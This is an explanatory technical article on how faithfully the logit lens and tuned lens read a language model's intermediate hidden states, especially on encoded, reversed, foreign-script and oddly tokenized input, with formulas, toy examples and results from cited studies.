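# How reliable logit lens and tuned lens readings are on unusual input formats

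## What do the logit lens and the tuned lens compute, and when is a reading faithful?

The logit lens and the tuned lens convert the numbers a language model holds partway through its calculation into a ranked list of words and word fragments. The model predicts the next piece of text through dozens of successive steps, and a user normally sees only the result of the last one. The logit lens comes from a blog post by nostalgebraist (2020), *interpreting GPT*. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) refined it into the tuned lens in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*.

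Both works used text similar to models' training data, unlike ciphers, reversed sentences or oddly split words. A lens returns a ranked list for any state, even one from a passage the model cannot process correctly, so a sensible-looking word at the top is not enough to show that the reading is right.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are often whole words or parts of words. Each model has its own fixed vocabulary of tokens and its own way of splitting text into them. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026). GPT-2, the OpenAI model that nostalgebraist examined, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, mostly English.

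The model first converts each token into a vector, or list of numbers, using a matrix called the input embedding. In the largest GPT-2, the vector has 1,600 numbers and passes through 48 layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector, so the vector at any depth is a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. The hidden state is the value of this sum at one token position after a particular layer. Each layer includes an attention mechanism, which lets a position use the states at earlier positions but not later ones. After the last layer, the model normalises the vector (rescales it to a standard size) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to get one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for the input embedding and, transposed, for the unembedding, but other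 models may use two separate matrices.

The model carries out this procedure at every position in the text, not only the last. Given "The cat sat on", it predicts at "The" what will follow "The", at "cat" what will follow "The cat", and so on. The hidden states above a token therefore start by representing that token and end by predicting the next one.

### The two formulas

Write $h_\ell$ for the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ for the update that this layer computes. Then

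$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Applying this repeatedly gives the model's final logits, starting from whichever layer one likes:

$$\text{logits} = \text{LayerNorm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{\ell' \ge \ell} F_{\ell'}(h_{\ell'})\Big)\, W_U$$

Here LayerNorm is the final normalisation and $W_U$ the unembedding. The logit lens keeps the first term and drops the sum:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\, W_U$$

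Belrose and colleagues point out that using the logit lens amounts to setting the contributions of all later layers to zero. A reading with 18 layers left is the output the model would give if those 18 layers added nothing.

The logit lens formula varies slightly between authors, so two papers that report "logit lens" results may have computed slightly different things. nostalgebraist normalised the state but left out the learned rescaling in LayerNorm. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula without normalisation. nostalgebraist later tried an extended version on the GPT-Neo models, where the plain version gave little of use. This version keeps the last layer's update, $\text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell + F_L(h_\ell))\,W_U$.

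All these versions assume that a concept at an intermediate layer already lies along the direction it will have at the output, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) states. A language model's design doesn't guarantee this. nostalgebraist imagined a model that performs the same computation as GPT-2, except that every layer first rotates its vectors in some arbitrary way. This model would lose no information and give the same answers, but the logit lens would produce gibberish. Real models seem to avoid this problem at least partly, and nostalgebraist's post suggests two plausible reasons. Each layer adds to the existing vector, so keeping the existing directions is easier than changing them, and the usual training penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones.

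The tuned lens relaxes the assumption. It passes the hidden state through a correction before the same final steps:

$$\text{TunedLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\, W_U$$

Every layer has its own pair $(A_\ell, b_\ell)$, called the translator. If the later layers add roughly the same thing on average whatever the input, the constant vector $b_\ell$ approximates their contribution better than the zero that the logit lens assumes. The matrix $A_\ell$ converts the state to the layout used at the final layer, which corrects for representational drift, the gradual change in that layout from layer to layer. The logit lens is the special case in which $A_\ell$ is the identity matrix and $b_\ell$ is zero, so it has no adjustable values. For vectors of 1,600 numbers, the tuned lens has about 2.56 million adjustable values per layer, which Belrose and colleagues fit to bring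 the reading as close as possible to the model's own final output.

### An ordinary sentence, layer by layer

nostalgebraist's main example is a stretch of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, which describes "an autoregressive language model with 175 billion parameters". GPT-2 reads it token by token. Consider the position of "aut", the opening token of "autoregressive". Before the first layer the state is simply the embedding of "aut", and the lens would return something very close to "aut". One layer later the reading already resembles the model's final output more than it resembles the input, as measured by KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Through the early layers the readings on this passage are sometimes nonsense and sometimes shallow guesses, words of the right part of speech or register and not much more. Further up, the top token at "aut"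 is "oreceptor", which would complete "autoreceptor". Higher still it changes to "oregressive".

The guesses develop similarly at other positions. After "GPT-3, an", the intermediate guesses include "enormous" and "massive". After "175", the lens shows "million" and later settles on a comma, although the abstract continues with "billion". This is GPT-2's own mistake, which the lens reflects accurately. In most cases, the model's final top token already ranks near the top by the middle of the network, even where it is not yet first.

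In a second example from the post, nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text in which the phrase "when people say plasma" occurs twice, stopping just before the second "plasma". GPT-2 predicted the word correctly, but "plasma" ranked far down in the readings until the very last layers. The model must have carried the word in some form all along, since it could copy it at the end. So even on plain English, with a model for which the lens works well, information can be present and in use without showing up near the top of a reading. nostalgebraist expected the states to hold information that scores over tokens do not reveal, and chose the name "lens" partly for this reason.

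### Four kinds of unusual input

Four departures from ordinary text recur in experiments. The examples below all start from "the cat sat".

| Kind of input | Example | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded | gur png fng | ROT-13, a simple cipher, moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet |
| Reversed | tas tac eht | The letters run backwards (some experiments reverse the order of words instead) |
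| Another language or script | кот сидел | Russian for roughly the same statement; "kot sidel" is the same Russian in Latin letters |
| Non-canonical tokenization | the / c / at / s / at | The spelling stays the same, but the cuts differ from those the model's own tokenizer would make |

These four cases overlap in practice. A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, reflects the text it was built from, so it tends to split a cipher into short fragments that rarely appear in that order in the model's training data. Some fragments also have associations, such as "png", a common image format. An odd reading on "gur png fng" may therefore come from the cipher, from the fragments, or from file names in the training data. Non-canonical tokenization overlaps least with the other cases because it leaves the visible text unchanged.

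How to interpret a lens reading also depends on whether the model is reading the unusual text or writing it. A person can paste in a ROT-13 message and ask for a reply in English, or ask in English for a reply in ROT-13. When the model writes in cipher, its final output at each step is a cipher fragment, so a lens that matches that output will show cipher fragments in the late layers. An English word in the middle layers is then interesting because it differs from what the model goes on to write. When the model only reads cipher, it still makes predictions at every position, and a lens displays them even though nobody normally looks at them.

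### What "faithful" can mean

A reading can be faithful in the sense that it agrees with the model's final output. This is the easiest sense to test. One can measure the KL divergence, in bits, between the reading's probabilities and the final ones, or count how often the top tokens match, without knowing what the text means. The tuned lens is trained directly to improve this agreement.

A reading is faithful in another sense if it shows decodable content, meaning content that some probe can recover from the hidden state. The logit lens has no fitted parts, so it can easily miss content laid out in an unfamiliar way, as the rotated model and the "plasma" text suggest. Conversely, Barez and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible fitted probe may compute a property from loosely related features, in which case its success reveals little about how the model represents that property. The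 tuned lens's translator is only a matrix and a constant, which reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

In the most demanding sense, a reading is faithful only if the model causally uses the content, so that changing it in the hidden state changes the output in the expected way. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate the standard test, activation patching, with a prompt about the Eiffel Tower that leads to "Paris" and a prompt asking which city the Colosseum is in, which leads to "Rome". They copy the hidden state at "Tower" from layer 20 of the Eiffel run into the same layer of the Colosseum run, and the model then answers "Paris". The logit lens reading of the copied state ranked "France" first and "Paris" only third. The patch shows that the state as a whole was enough to change the answer, but because the patch copied the whole state, it does not show that the direction the lens labels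 "Paris" caused the change.

Ablation comes closer to testing a particular reading, since it removes a single direction and leaves the rest. But as Barez and colleagues note, the output may stay the same because the model holds the same information elsewhere. Belrose and colleagues give two criteria for a faithful lens. Directions that are important to the lens's output should also be important to the model's, and changing the activations along those directions should move both outputs the same way. For example, a change that doubles the lens's probability for "dog" should have a similar effect on the model's.

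Few published readings have this kind of support, and careful authors say so. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between scripts, describes its logit lens results as a sign of decodability rather than direct causal evidence. It also limits them to the last ten layers, where fragments of romanised words are legible. Choosing layers for their legibility is a reasonable precaution, but it doesn't show what the earlier layers contain.

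A reading can be faithful in one sense but not another on the same prompt. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compared the logit lens, the tuned lens and the paper's own Jacobian lens on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Jacobian lens multiplies the hidden state by a matrix recording how changes at that layer affect the final layer, averaged over many texts. On one prompt, the model reaches the answer "red" by way of "Mars". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the model's depth onward. This predicts the output very well but fails as an account of the intermediate steps, since "Mars" appears only at lower ranks in some layers. The logit lens gave meaningless fragments below 58% depth but tracked both "Mars" and "red" above that.

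The authors picked that prompt to illustrate the failure, so it doesn't show how often the failure occurs. Their broader comparison is better evidence. It used six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate word that is not in the input and is not the answer. The tuned lens recovered this word less well than the logit and Jacobian lenses, though it predicted the model's output best at every depth. The Jacobian lens recovered the word best but was the worst at predicting the output through most of the network. On multi-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's directions also disturbed the output about twice as much as removing those of the logit or tuned lens. The authors invented the Jacobian lens and tested it on their own company's models, so independent replication would be welcome. Still, the tuned lens's lead at prediction is expected from its training, and that lead did not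 carry over to the other tests.

In the same comparison, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens in the first third of the network came almost entirely from the constant $b_\ell$, and the matrix $A_\ell$ contributed almost nothing. Since $b_\ell$ is the same for every input, whether a sonnet or a string of ROT-13, almost all of the improvement in those layers reflects what outputs usually look like rather than the particular text.

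### The word being read and the word to come

Someone who applies a lens to "gur png fng" usually wants to know whether the model has recognised "png" as "cat". But the lens reading at that position is a prediction of the token after "png". Even if the model has deciphered the word perfectly, we shouldn't expect "cat" to rank highly, because the next token is probably the start of "fng".

This holds for text that the model takes in rather than generates. *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (2026) reports readings taken while a user was speaking to a speech model that can listen and talk at once. When the current token was "pros", the intermediate reading was "and", which was the user's next token. At "and", the readings were "con" and "cons", and the user went on to say "cons". At "explain", they were "why", "how" and "personal", but the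 user said "their". These are only a few illustrative cases, but in all of them, even where the prediction was wrong, the readings look like continuations rather than the word just heard.

Traces of the current word survive in some models more than in others. In GPT-2, the current word is almost never the top prediction after the first layer, though nostalgebraist found that it often keeps a rank in the hundreds or thousands out of some 50,000, and that the first "plasma" in the repeated text ranks strikingly high. In BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens's top token is often the input token in more than half the layers. The current word's appearance in a BLOOM reading may therefore not be a sign of recognition, since it could just as well be the input passing through with little change.

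Words from further ahead can also appear in a reading. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tried to predict the tokens two or more places later from a single hidden state in GPT-J-6B. At some layers, their predictions matched the model's own later predictions more than 48% of the time. An English word that appears in a reading taken in the middle of a cipher might therefore be the deciphered current word, a guess at the next one, or part of an answer that the model is already preparing, and the reading alone does not show which.

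Splitting a word into several tokens also complicates a reading. Attention only reaches backwards, so at the "c" of "c / at" the model has not yet processed the "at", and "cat" in a reading there can only be a guess. The model can recognize the word at the last fragment at the earliest. A lens also has one entry per vocabulary token, so it cannot show a word that the vocabulary lacks. For example, the best Gurnee and colleagues' lens could show for "photosynthesis" was "phot".

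Two of their prompts, a protein written as a string of letters and a face drawn in keyboard characters, are close to unusual formats. The tuned lens gave the next letter of the sequence for the protein and blank space for the face, while the logit lens gave mostly noise for both. The Jacobian lens found a coherent series of concepts in the same hidden states, so those states contained relevant content that the two standard lenses did not show.

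An experimenter can partly avoid the problem by writing a prompt in which the word of interest *is* the next token, for instance by asking for the plain English and taking the reading just before the answer. Lincroft and colleagues likewise observed that the logit lens works best when the continuation is a single predictable token. However, such a reading concerns the answer, and the model may have worked out "cat" only because it was asked to. Gurnee and colleagues found evidence that the question matters. They showed Claude identical passages after two different questions and read its states with the Jacobian lens. When the question was what word comes next, "past" never appeared in the readings of a past-tense passage, even though the model continued in the past tense. When the question was about when the events took place, "past" appeared while the model was still processing the passage.

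## Why do readings from early layers often look like nonsense?

Early readings are often unintelligible even on plain English. For example, nostalgebraist mentions "Garland" as one of the early GPT-2 readings in *interpreting GPT*. The model may not have computed anything useful yet, or the hidden state may hold useful content in a form that the unembedding can't decode. Both causes occur, often in the same layer.

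### An invented model with three words

The layout problem has several sources, and a toy example helps to separate them. The example model has a vocabulary of three words ("cat", "dog" and "fish"), a hidden state of three numbers, and no normalisation. Its unembedding takes the score for "cat" from axis 1, "dog" from axis 2 and "fish" from axis 3.

Suppose an early layer stores "cat" as (0, 2, 0). The lens treats these numbers as scores, and the softmax gives

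$$P(\text{dog}) = \frac{e^2}{e^0 + e^2 + e^0} = \frac{7.39}{9.39} \approx 0.79$$

Suppose a model has three possible output words, and its unembedding reads "cat" from axis 1 and "dog" from axis 2. If an early layer stores "cat" on axis 2, as the state (0, 2, 0), the logit lens wrongly gives "dog" a probability of 0.79 and the other two words about 0.11 each. If later layers add (3, −2, 0), the final state is (3, 0, 0) and the model outputs "cat" with probability 0.91. The early state already represented "cat", but the lens skips the update that moves it to axis 1. This is called basis misalignment, which means that the early layer and the unembedding use different directions for the same thing. If the early layer also stores "dog" on axis 1, the lens swaps the two words every time. A matrix that exchanges the two axes can correct the swap, but adding a constant to every state can't.

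Suppose instead that the early layer puts "cat" on the correct axis, but every word's state also has an extra 3 on axis 3, which later layers always remove. The state for "cat" is (2, 0, 3), which reads as "fish" with probability 0.71. The state for "dog" also reads as "fish". This time, subtracting a constant 3 from axis 3 is enough to correct every reading.

### The average that the lens leaves out

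The "fish" error has a counterpart in real models. Belrose and colleagues point out that if the later layers' average contribution is far from zero, leaving it out gives the final normalisation and unembedding a kind of vector they don't normally receive.

Researchers measured the resulting bias by averaging the probability that the lens gives each vocabulary token over a large sample of text, then comparing these averages with those for the model's final output. An unbiased lens would give the same averages. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model from 2021, the KL divergence between the two was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. That is hundreds of times larger than the 0.0068 bits they found between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models in one family that differ 75-fold in size. On a passage from a well-known machine learning abstract, the lens gave nothing interpretable for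 GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21, even in the extended version that keeps the last layer's update. These results are from 2023, when GPT-Neo was already old, and it is a bad case for the logit lens.

Later work shows that the bias favours less common tokens. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) sorted top readings from GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B by how common each token is in English Wikipedia. In early layers the logit lens mostly returned tokens outside the thousand most common, a pattern that "Garland" fits. Such tokens make up only 35–40% of running text, but the vocabulary contains tens of thousands of them, so a more or less random reading will usually be one of them.

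The tuned lens gave nearly the opposite result. In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of its top tokens were among the ten most common, compared with about 33% of the model's final predictions. Gupta and colleagues conclude that early layers predict common words because they have little context to use. However, a translator's constant could produce common words regardless of the state. To test for something like this, Gupta and colleagues retrained the translators with the influence of "the" cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most frequent early reading. This gives their view some support, but the example they show covers only one token. The rare words in the logit lens reading are poor evidence of what the state contains at that depth, whether or not their view is right.

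### Rogue dimensions and drift

In some models, a few coordinates of the hidden state, called rogue dimensions, grow far larger than the rest, but only at some layers. Belrose and colleagues found that layer 4 of Pythia 12B introduces two of them. If a lens depends on whether a rogue dimension is present, it will do badly at some layers for reasons unrelated to the words the state encodes.

Normalisation is one likely cause. Give the toy model a fourth axis that the unembedding ignores, and let the state for "cat" be (2, 0, 0, 100). Many recent models normalise a vector by dividing it by the root mean square of its entries, which here is about 50. The lens's score for "cat" therefore shrinks from 2 to 0.04, and its probability is 0.34, barely above the 0.33 of a random guess. If later layers remove the 100 before the final normalisation, the model itself still outputs "cat" with probability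 0.79.

Belrose and colleagues also compared the covariance of hidden states between layers. A covariance matrix records how much each coordinate varies across many tokens and which coordinates vary together. They scored the likeness of two such matrices, $A$ and $B$, by

$$\frac{\langle A, B\rangle_F}{\lVert A\rVert_F\,\lVert B\rVert_F}$$

The similarity score multiplies two layers' covariance matrices entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the matrices' overall sizes. Matrices that differ only in scale therefore score 1, even if one layer's states are much longer. In Pythia 12B, the two rogue dimensions dominated the comparison. Without them, the score fell smoothly as the layers moved further apart, which is the representational drift that the tuned lens tries to correct. The covariance also often changes sharply at the final layer. This is a problem for the logit lens because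 it reads all earlier states as if they were laid out like the final layer's.

A change in covariance doesn't prove that the same content has moved, since a layer that computes something new also changes the covariance. But there is separate evidence that neighbouring layers mostly share a layout. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped adjacent ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models, and the models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy without retraining. If every layer used its own layout, a layer could hardly process a state taken from a different depth. So the drift from one layer to the next is probably small, and early readings suffer because it accumulates. The first layer is an exception. Removing it was catastrophic, and Belrose and colleagues saw the same when they deleted layers from Pythia 6.9B.

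### One shared matrix or two

Each layer only adds to the input embedding, so the earliest hidden states tend to resemble it. The lens's readings of these states depend partly on whether the model uses the same matrix for input and output, a design called weight tying. GPT-2, GPT-Neo-2.7B and the Qwen3 models up to 4B tie their weights, while Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and the Qwen3 models from 8B up use two separate matrices.

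With tied weights, the model uses the same vector to represent "cat" at the input and to compute the logit for "cat" at the output. The reading before the first layer is therefore roughly "cat", as it was with "aut" in GPT-2. If the following layers leave that vector mostly in place, later readings will still be "cat". This may be why the input token is so often the top reading in BLOOM and OPT 125M. In BLOOM 560M, the logit lens gives it a very high probability at many positions. Belrose and colleagues document the pattern but don't explain its cause.

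When a model has separate input and output matrices, a token's input and output vectors need not be similar. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) found that their average cosine similarity was 0.012 in an untied version of OLMo-1B, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. A logit lens applied to that model's raw embedding of "cat" should therefore be hardly more likely to return "cat" than any other token. Rotating one whole space to fit the other raised the similarity to 0.440, and the best linear map raised it to 0.574, so the two matrices hold related information arranged differently.

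One might expect tying to make early layers easier to read, but Lopardo and colleagues found the reverse. In the tied version of OLMo-1B, the shared matrix came out much closer to an untied model's output matrix (0.719 after linear alignment) than to its input matrix (0.525). They trace this to training, where the output side supplied about 70% of the signal that shaped the shared matrix in the first 1,000 steps. Amplifying the input side's share fivefold moved the matrix in the expected direction, though only slightly. The early layers of a tied model thus have to work with vectors that training shaped mainly for prediction. Lopardo and colleagues then fitted tuned lenses and recorded how far their readings at the input layer remained from the final output:

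| Tied model | Divergence | Untied model | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 9.2 bits | OLMo-1B-0724 | 7.0 bits |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | about 17 bits | Pythia-2.8B | about 7 bits |
| Qwen3-4B | about 25 bits | Qwen3-8B | about 12 bits |

The OLMo pair is the cleanest comparison, though the two runs used different versions of the training data. The Qwen3 models differ in size as well as in tying, and each row compares only one tied model with one untied model. Some of the values are suspiciously large. A reading that gave equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in GPT-Neo's vocabulary could be at most 15.6 bits from the final output, but the fitted lens was further away than that, so training apparently did not find a good translator in the steps allowed. The table is stronger evidence that early states in tied models are hard to convert into predictions than that they contain less information.

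Weight tying could easily mislead someone comparing models on strange text. Qwen3-4B uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, while Qwen3-8B uses separate ones. The two models share a tokenizer, so both receive the same fragments of a ROT-13 message. Early readings would probably echo those fragments in the 4B model and look unrelated to them in the 8B model, even if both decipher the message equally well.

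### Measurements on newer models

Early-layer readings are still a problem. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) applied the logit lens to every layer of 50 models. The median divergence between readings from adjacent layers of the same model was 3.0 bits per byte of text, with a standard deviation of 13. This was larger than the median divergence between the final outputs of models of different types, which was 2.2. Models tolerate the loss of a middle layer well, so it seems unlikely that the underlying computation changes this much at each layer. Some of the divergence probably comes from errors in the readings.

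How much a tuned lens improves on the logit lens varies widely. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) scored how readily each lens detects the relevant answer. For geography prompts at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, the score rose from 0.260 with the logit lens to 0.698 with a tuned lens. At layer 27 of a Qwen model, it rose from 0.002 to 0.576. Layer 27 is that model's final layer, so poor readings aren't confined to early layers, and the tuned lens did not fix Gemma's final layer. Nonlinear detection found content at earlier layers than either lens did, which is fairly direct evidence that some content is present in a form that no rotation or added constant makes readable.

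*Darkness Visible* (2026) allows a rough estimate of how much of the failure in early layers comes from layout. It compares the logit lens and tuned lens on 204,800 tokens in a 12-layer model, counting how often each lens's top reading is the correct next token.

| Depth | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Layer 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Layer 3 | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| Layer 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
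| Layer 9 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| Layer 11 (last) | 39.0% | 39.0% |

At layer 0, the logit lens's next-word accuracy is 36 percentage points below the final output's, and the translator recovers 6 of those points. The other 30 remain either because the model hasn't made the prediction yet or because it has stored the prediction in a way that a linear correction misses. The table doesn't show which, but it suggests that most early next-word readings would still be wrong after realigning the axes. Some correct readings are also lost in later layers. Under the tuned lens, about 47% of tokens were right at some layer, compared with 39% at the final output.

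The choice of lens hardly matters for some purposes. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) replaced the logit lens with a tuned lens in a study of yes/no questions and found no significant effect on its results, though this check was exploratory, with 100 prompts and a single training run. A plausible reason is that the study compared a positive and a negative label, and a bias that shifts both equally cancels out. The bias does not cancel this way when a lens is used to pick one word from the whole vocabulary.

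### When the model has something to show

Early layers do different work from late ones, so misalignment is only part of the explanation. Lad and colleagues propose four stages of processing, based on GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models of up to 6.9 billion parameters.

In the opening layers, the model joins neighbouring tokens into words and names, a process called detokenization. Attention in these layers falls disproportionately on the previous five tokens. In Pythia 2.8B, an attention head in layer 2 carries information from the earlier pieces of a four-token word to its last piece.

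The next stage, feature engineering, lasts until roughly halfway through the network. The model computes properties of the text that may be useful later, and separate probing studies recover facts such as places and dates with increasing accuracy over these layers. The logit lens shows almost none of this, and the divergence between its readings and the final output barely falls.

After the midpoint, in the stage Lad and colleagues call prediction ensembling, many neurons start to raise the probability of particular tokens, and the readings approach the model's final output much faster. These neurons are most common at about 85% of the model's depth. In the last few layers, neurons that lower the probability of particular tokens outnumber them. This stage, called residual sharpening, removes leftover candidates and adjusts the model's confidence. In some Pythia models, the readings become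 less certain at the very end.

On this account, a model can do a great deal of computation in its first half that the logit lens isn't suited to display. But the evidence for the midpoint is less independent than it looks, because both of the methods behind it rely on the unembedding. Lad and colleagues measured convergence with the logit lens and identified prediction neurons by multiplying neuron weights by the unembedding. Both methods would miss an early neuron that promotes "cat" in a different basis. Some of the change at the midpoint could therefore be existing content becoming readable to these methods rather than new content appearing.

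Gupta and colleagues tested the timing without using a lens. They took hidden states from Pythia-6.9B while it judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, and copied them into a run where it answered a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter from A to D when they copied the states in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did so in a later layer. The early states evidently hadn't yet committed the model to one kind of answer, so at least part of what the lens misses in early layers is a decision the model hasn't made yet.

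Lad and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy, and an average over a million tokens hides large differences between tokens. For example, in the model that *Darkness Visible* examined, "Lincoln" was the top reading after "Abraham" from layer 0 onward.

### Why unusual input makes this worse

Lad and colleagues chose test text close to the models' training data, so their timings don't carry over directly to ciphers or odd tokenizations. On those inputs, meaningful readings probably appear later. Given "gur png fng", a model has to join unfamiliar fragments and work out the letter shift before it has the words "the cat sat" and can start building the features it would normally build from them. Each step uses some of a fixed number of layers. Content that appears in the middle layers on plain text may therefore appear only in the last few layers, only at a later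 position in the text, or never.

Several results on ordinary text fit this expectation. With the tuned lens, Gupta and colleagues found that models settle on punctuation and words like "the" in earlier layers than nouns and verbs, and that the first token of a multi-token fact takes more layers than the tokens that follow it. Barez and colleagues note that when a model must continue a complex pattern, readings may stay flat through the early and middle layers and settle only in the last few. *Lngram* (2026) gives a model an additional memory for short runs of consecutive elements. After an initial rise at layer 1, its logit lens readings were closer to the final output than the baseline's at most layers. If help with familiar combinations lets predictions form in earlier layers, unfamiliar combinations should delay them, though nobody in these studies measured that on encoded text.

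A nonsense reading doesn't show which kind of delay caused it. For example, we can add a fourth axis, which the unembedding ignores, to the toy model with a constant 3 on axis 3. A state with no information about "cat" is (0, 0, 3, 0). Once the model has deciphered "cat" and stored it on the fourth axis, the state is (0, 0, 3, 2). Without normalisation, the lens returns "fish" with probability 0.91 for both states.

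Misses of this kind are common even on ordinary tasks. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared the logit lens with Patchscopes, a method that copies a hidden state into a separate prompt and has the model describe it. Over 8,864 reasoning steps from three models, the two methods agreed 75.6% of the time at middle depth. In nearly all the other cases, Patchscopes found the correct answer and the logit lens didn't. The paper therefore calls the logit lens conservative, which is fair for its purpose. But the comparison only measured whether each method found the correct answer, so a confident wrong reading, such as "dog" instead of "cat", would count only as a miss.

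The logit lens also tends to rank rare tokens too highly, which makes its readings harder to interpret on strange text. A fragment that would be obvious noise on a Wikipedia article can look like part of the cipher in an early reading of ROT-13. Without a baseline from ordinary text at the same layer, an odd fragment, or an English word in a reading of Russian text, isn't evidence of anything. Some researchers who split words into unusual pieces decode early states with the input embedding instead, because the model's representation of a reassembled word may resemble that word's input vector long before it affects the prediction.

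## What do learned translators correct, and what does their training text leave out?

The tuned lens corrects many of the layout problems that spoil early readings. Researchers nearly always train it on ordinary text, however, so it may never have learned to read a direction that the model uses only for ciphers or other unusual input. They also train it to reproduce the model's final output, so on such input it may show what the model is about to write instead of what the model has worked out.

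### How the translators learn

For each layer, Belrose and colleagues leave the model unchanged and adjust the translator to minimise the average KL divergence from the final output:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q_\ell)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_v p(v)\,\log_2\frac{p(v)}{q_\ell(v)}\right]$$

$p(v)$ is the model's final probability for token $v$, and $q_\ell(v)$ is the token's probability in the reading at layer $\ell$. In the three-word toy model, an early layer stores "cat" as (0, 2, 0), which the logit lens reads as "dog", while the final state is (3, 0, 0). The divergence between $p$ and $q_\ell$ is 2.57 bits. A translator that swaps axes 1 and 2 lowers it to 0.08 bits, and also multiplying the result by 1.5 lowers it to zero.

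The translator starts as the identity map, so before training the tuned lens is the same as the logit lens. Training lasts 250 steps of $2^{18}$ (262,144) tokens each, or about 65 million tokens. Belrose and colleagues took the tokens from the validation set of the model's own pretraining data where they could. GPT-2 and BLOOM have no public validation set, so for those models they used the Pile, a large and mostly English collection of web pages, books, papers and code. BLOOM is multilingual, so its translators learned from a much narrower range of text than the model did.

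Many probes are trained on correct answers, such as the true next token, so they can pick up information that the model never uses. Training does not reward the tuned lens for doing this, because being more accurate than the model does not lower its loss. The tuned lens also keeps the model's unembedding. Belrose and colleagues found that learning a new unembedding for each layer took many more training steps and often gave worse results.

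On held-out text from the same sources, the tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and lower perplexity in every model tested. Perplexity measures uncertainty about the next token, so a value of 10 is like choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The improvement in BLOOM 560M held whether or not the lens kept the model's last layer, so the tuned lens does more than nostalgebraist's extended logit lens.

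### Using a lens on another layer or model

Belrose and colleagues also tested Pythia 12B translators on layers other than the ones they were trained on, and measured how much worse they predicted the next token. This transfer penalty was small between nearby layers and larger when the two layers' covariance matrices were less similar, with a rank correlation of −0.78 between penalty and similarity. Translators did worse when moved from a layer with rogue dimensions to one without them than when moved in the opposite direction.

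Something similar may hold for text formats. If the hidden states for ROT-13 text have a very different covariance from those for ordinary text at the same layer, a translator trained on ordinary text will probably do badly on them. This is a guess, since the −0.78 comes from comparing layers on one kind of text.

A second test applied a lens trained on one model to another. Vicuna 13B is a chat model made by further training LLaMA 13B. Belrose and colleagues trained a lens on each model, using RedPajama, an open imitation of LLaMA's training data. They then used the LLaMA translators on Vicuna, with Vicuna's own unembedding. On RedPajama text, the LLaMA lens was at worst 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's final output than Vicuna's own lens. If a token averages four bytes, this is a modest but not trivial gap of about 1.2 bits per token. On a set of Anthropic's chat data, the two lenses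 did not differ significantly.

None of these tests used encoded or reversed text. The first changed the layer and the second changed the model. Both lenses in the chat comparison were trained on RedPajama rather than chat, so both could have become much worse on chat and still scored the same. The result is good evidence that fine-tuning mostly preserves the layout of hidden states, as Belrose and colleagues concluded, but it doesn't measure how much worse a lens gets when the text changes.

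### Directions that ordinary text hardly uses

Suppose ordinary text in the toy world mentions only cats and dogs, so the third number is zero in every early state. A translator that fits this text perfectly is

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1.5 & a \\ 1.5 & 0 & b \\ 0 & 0 & c \end{pmatrix}$$

The values of $a$, $b$ and $c$ don't affect the training loss, because they only ever multiply zero. Training doesn't correct them either. At each step, the change to $A$ is proportional to $g\,h_\ell^\top$, where $g$ measures how the loss changes with the translator's output. Every entry in the third column of this product is a multiple of the state's third number, which is zero, so the column gets no correction. Apart from a small effect of weight decay (a general penalty on large values), it keeps the values it had in the identity map, $a = b = 0$ and $c = 1$.

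Suppose the model now reads a cipher, and the early layer stores the deciphered "cat" on axis 3, as (0, 0, 2). Later layers move it to axis 1, and the model outputs "cat". The translator leaves the early state unchanged, so the tuned lens returns "fish" with probability 0.79, the same as the logit lens. A translator with $a = 1.5$ and $c = 0$ would have returned "cat" with probability 0.91, but training does not favour it because it fits the training text no better than the first translator.

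Real hidden states usually vary at least slightly in every direction. But near the best fit, the extra loss from an error in $A$ grows roughly with the square of the values along the affected direction. If those values are a tenth of the usual size, training constrains the translator about a hundred times less in that direction. With only 250 training steps, the translator may hardly change there.

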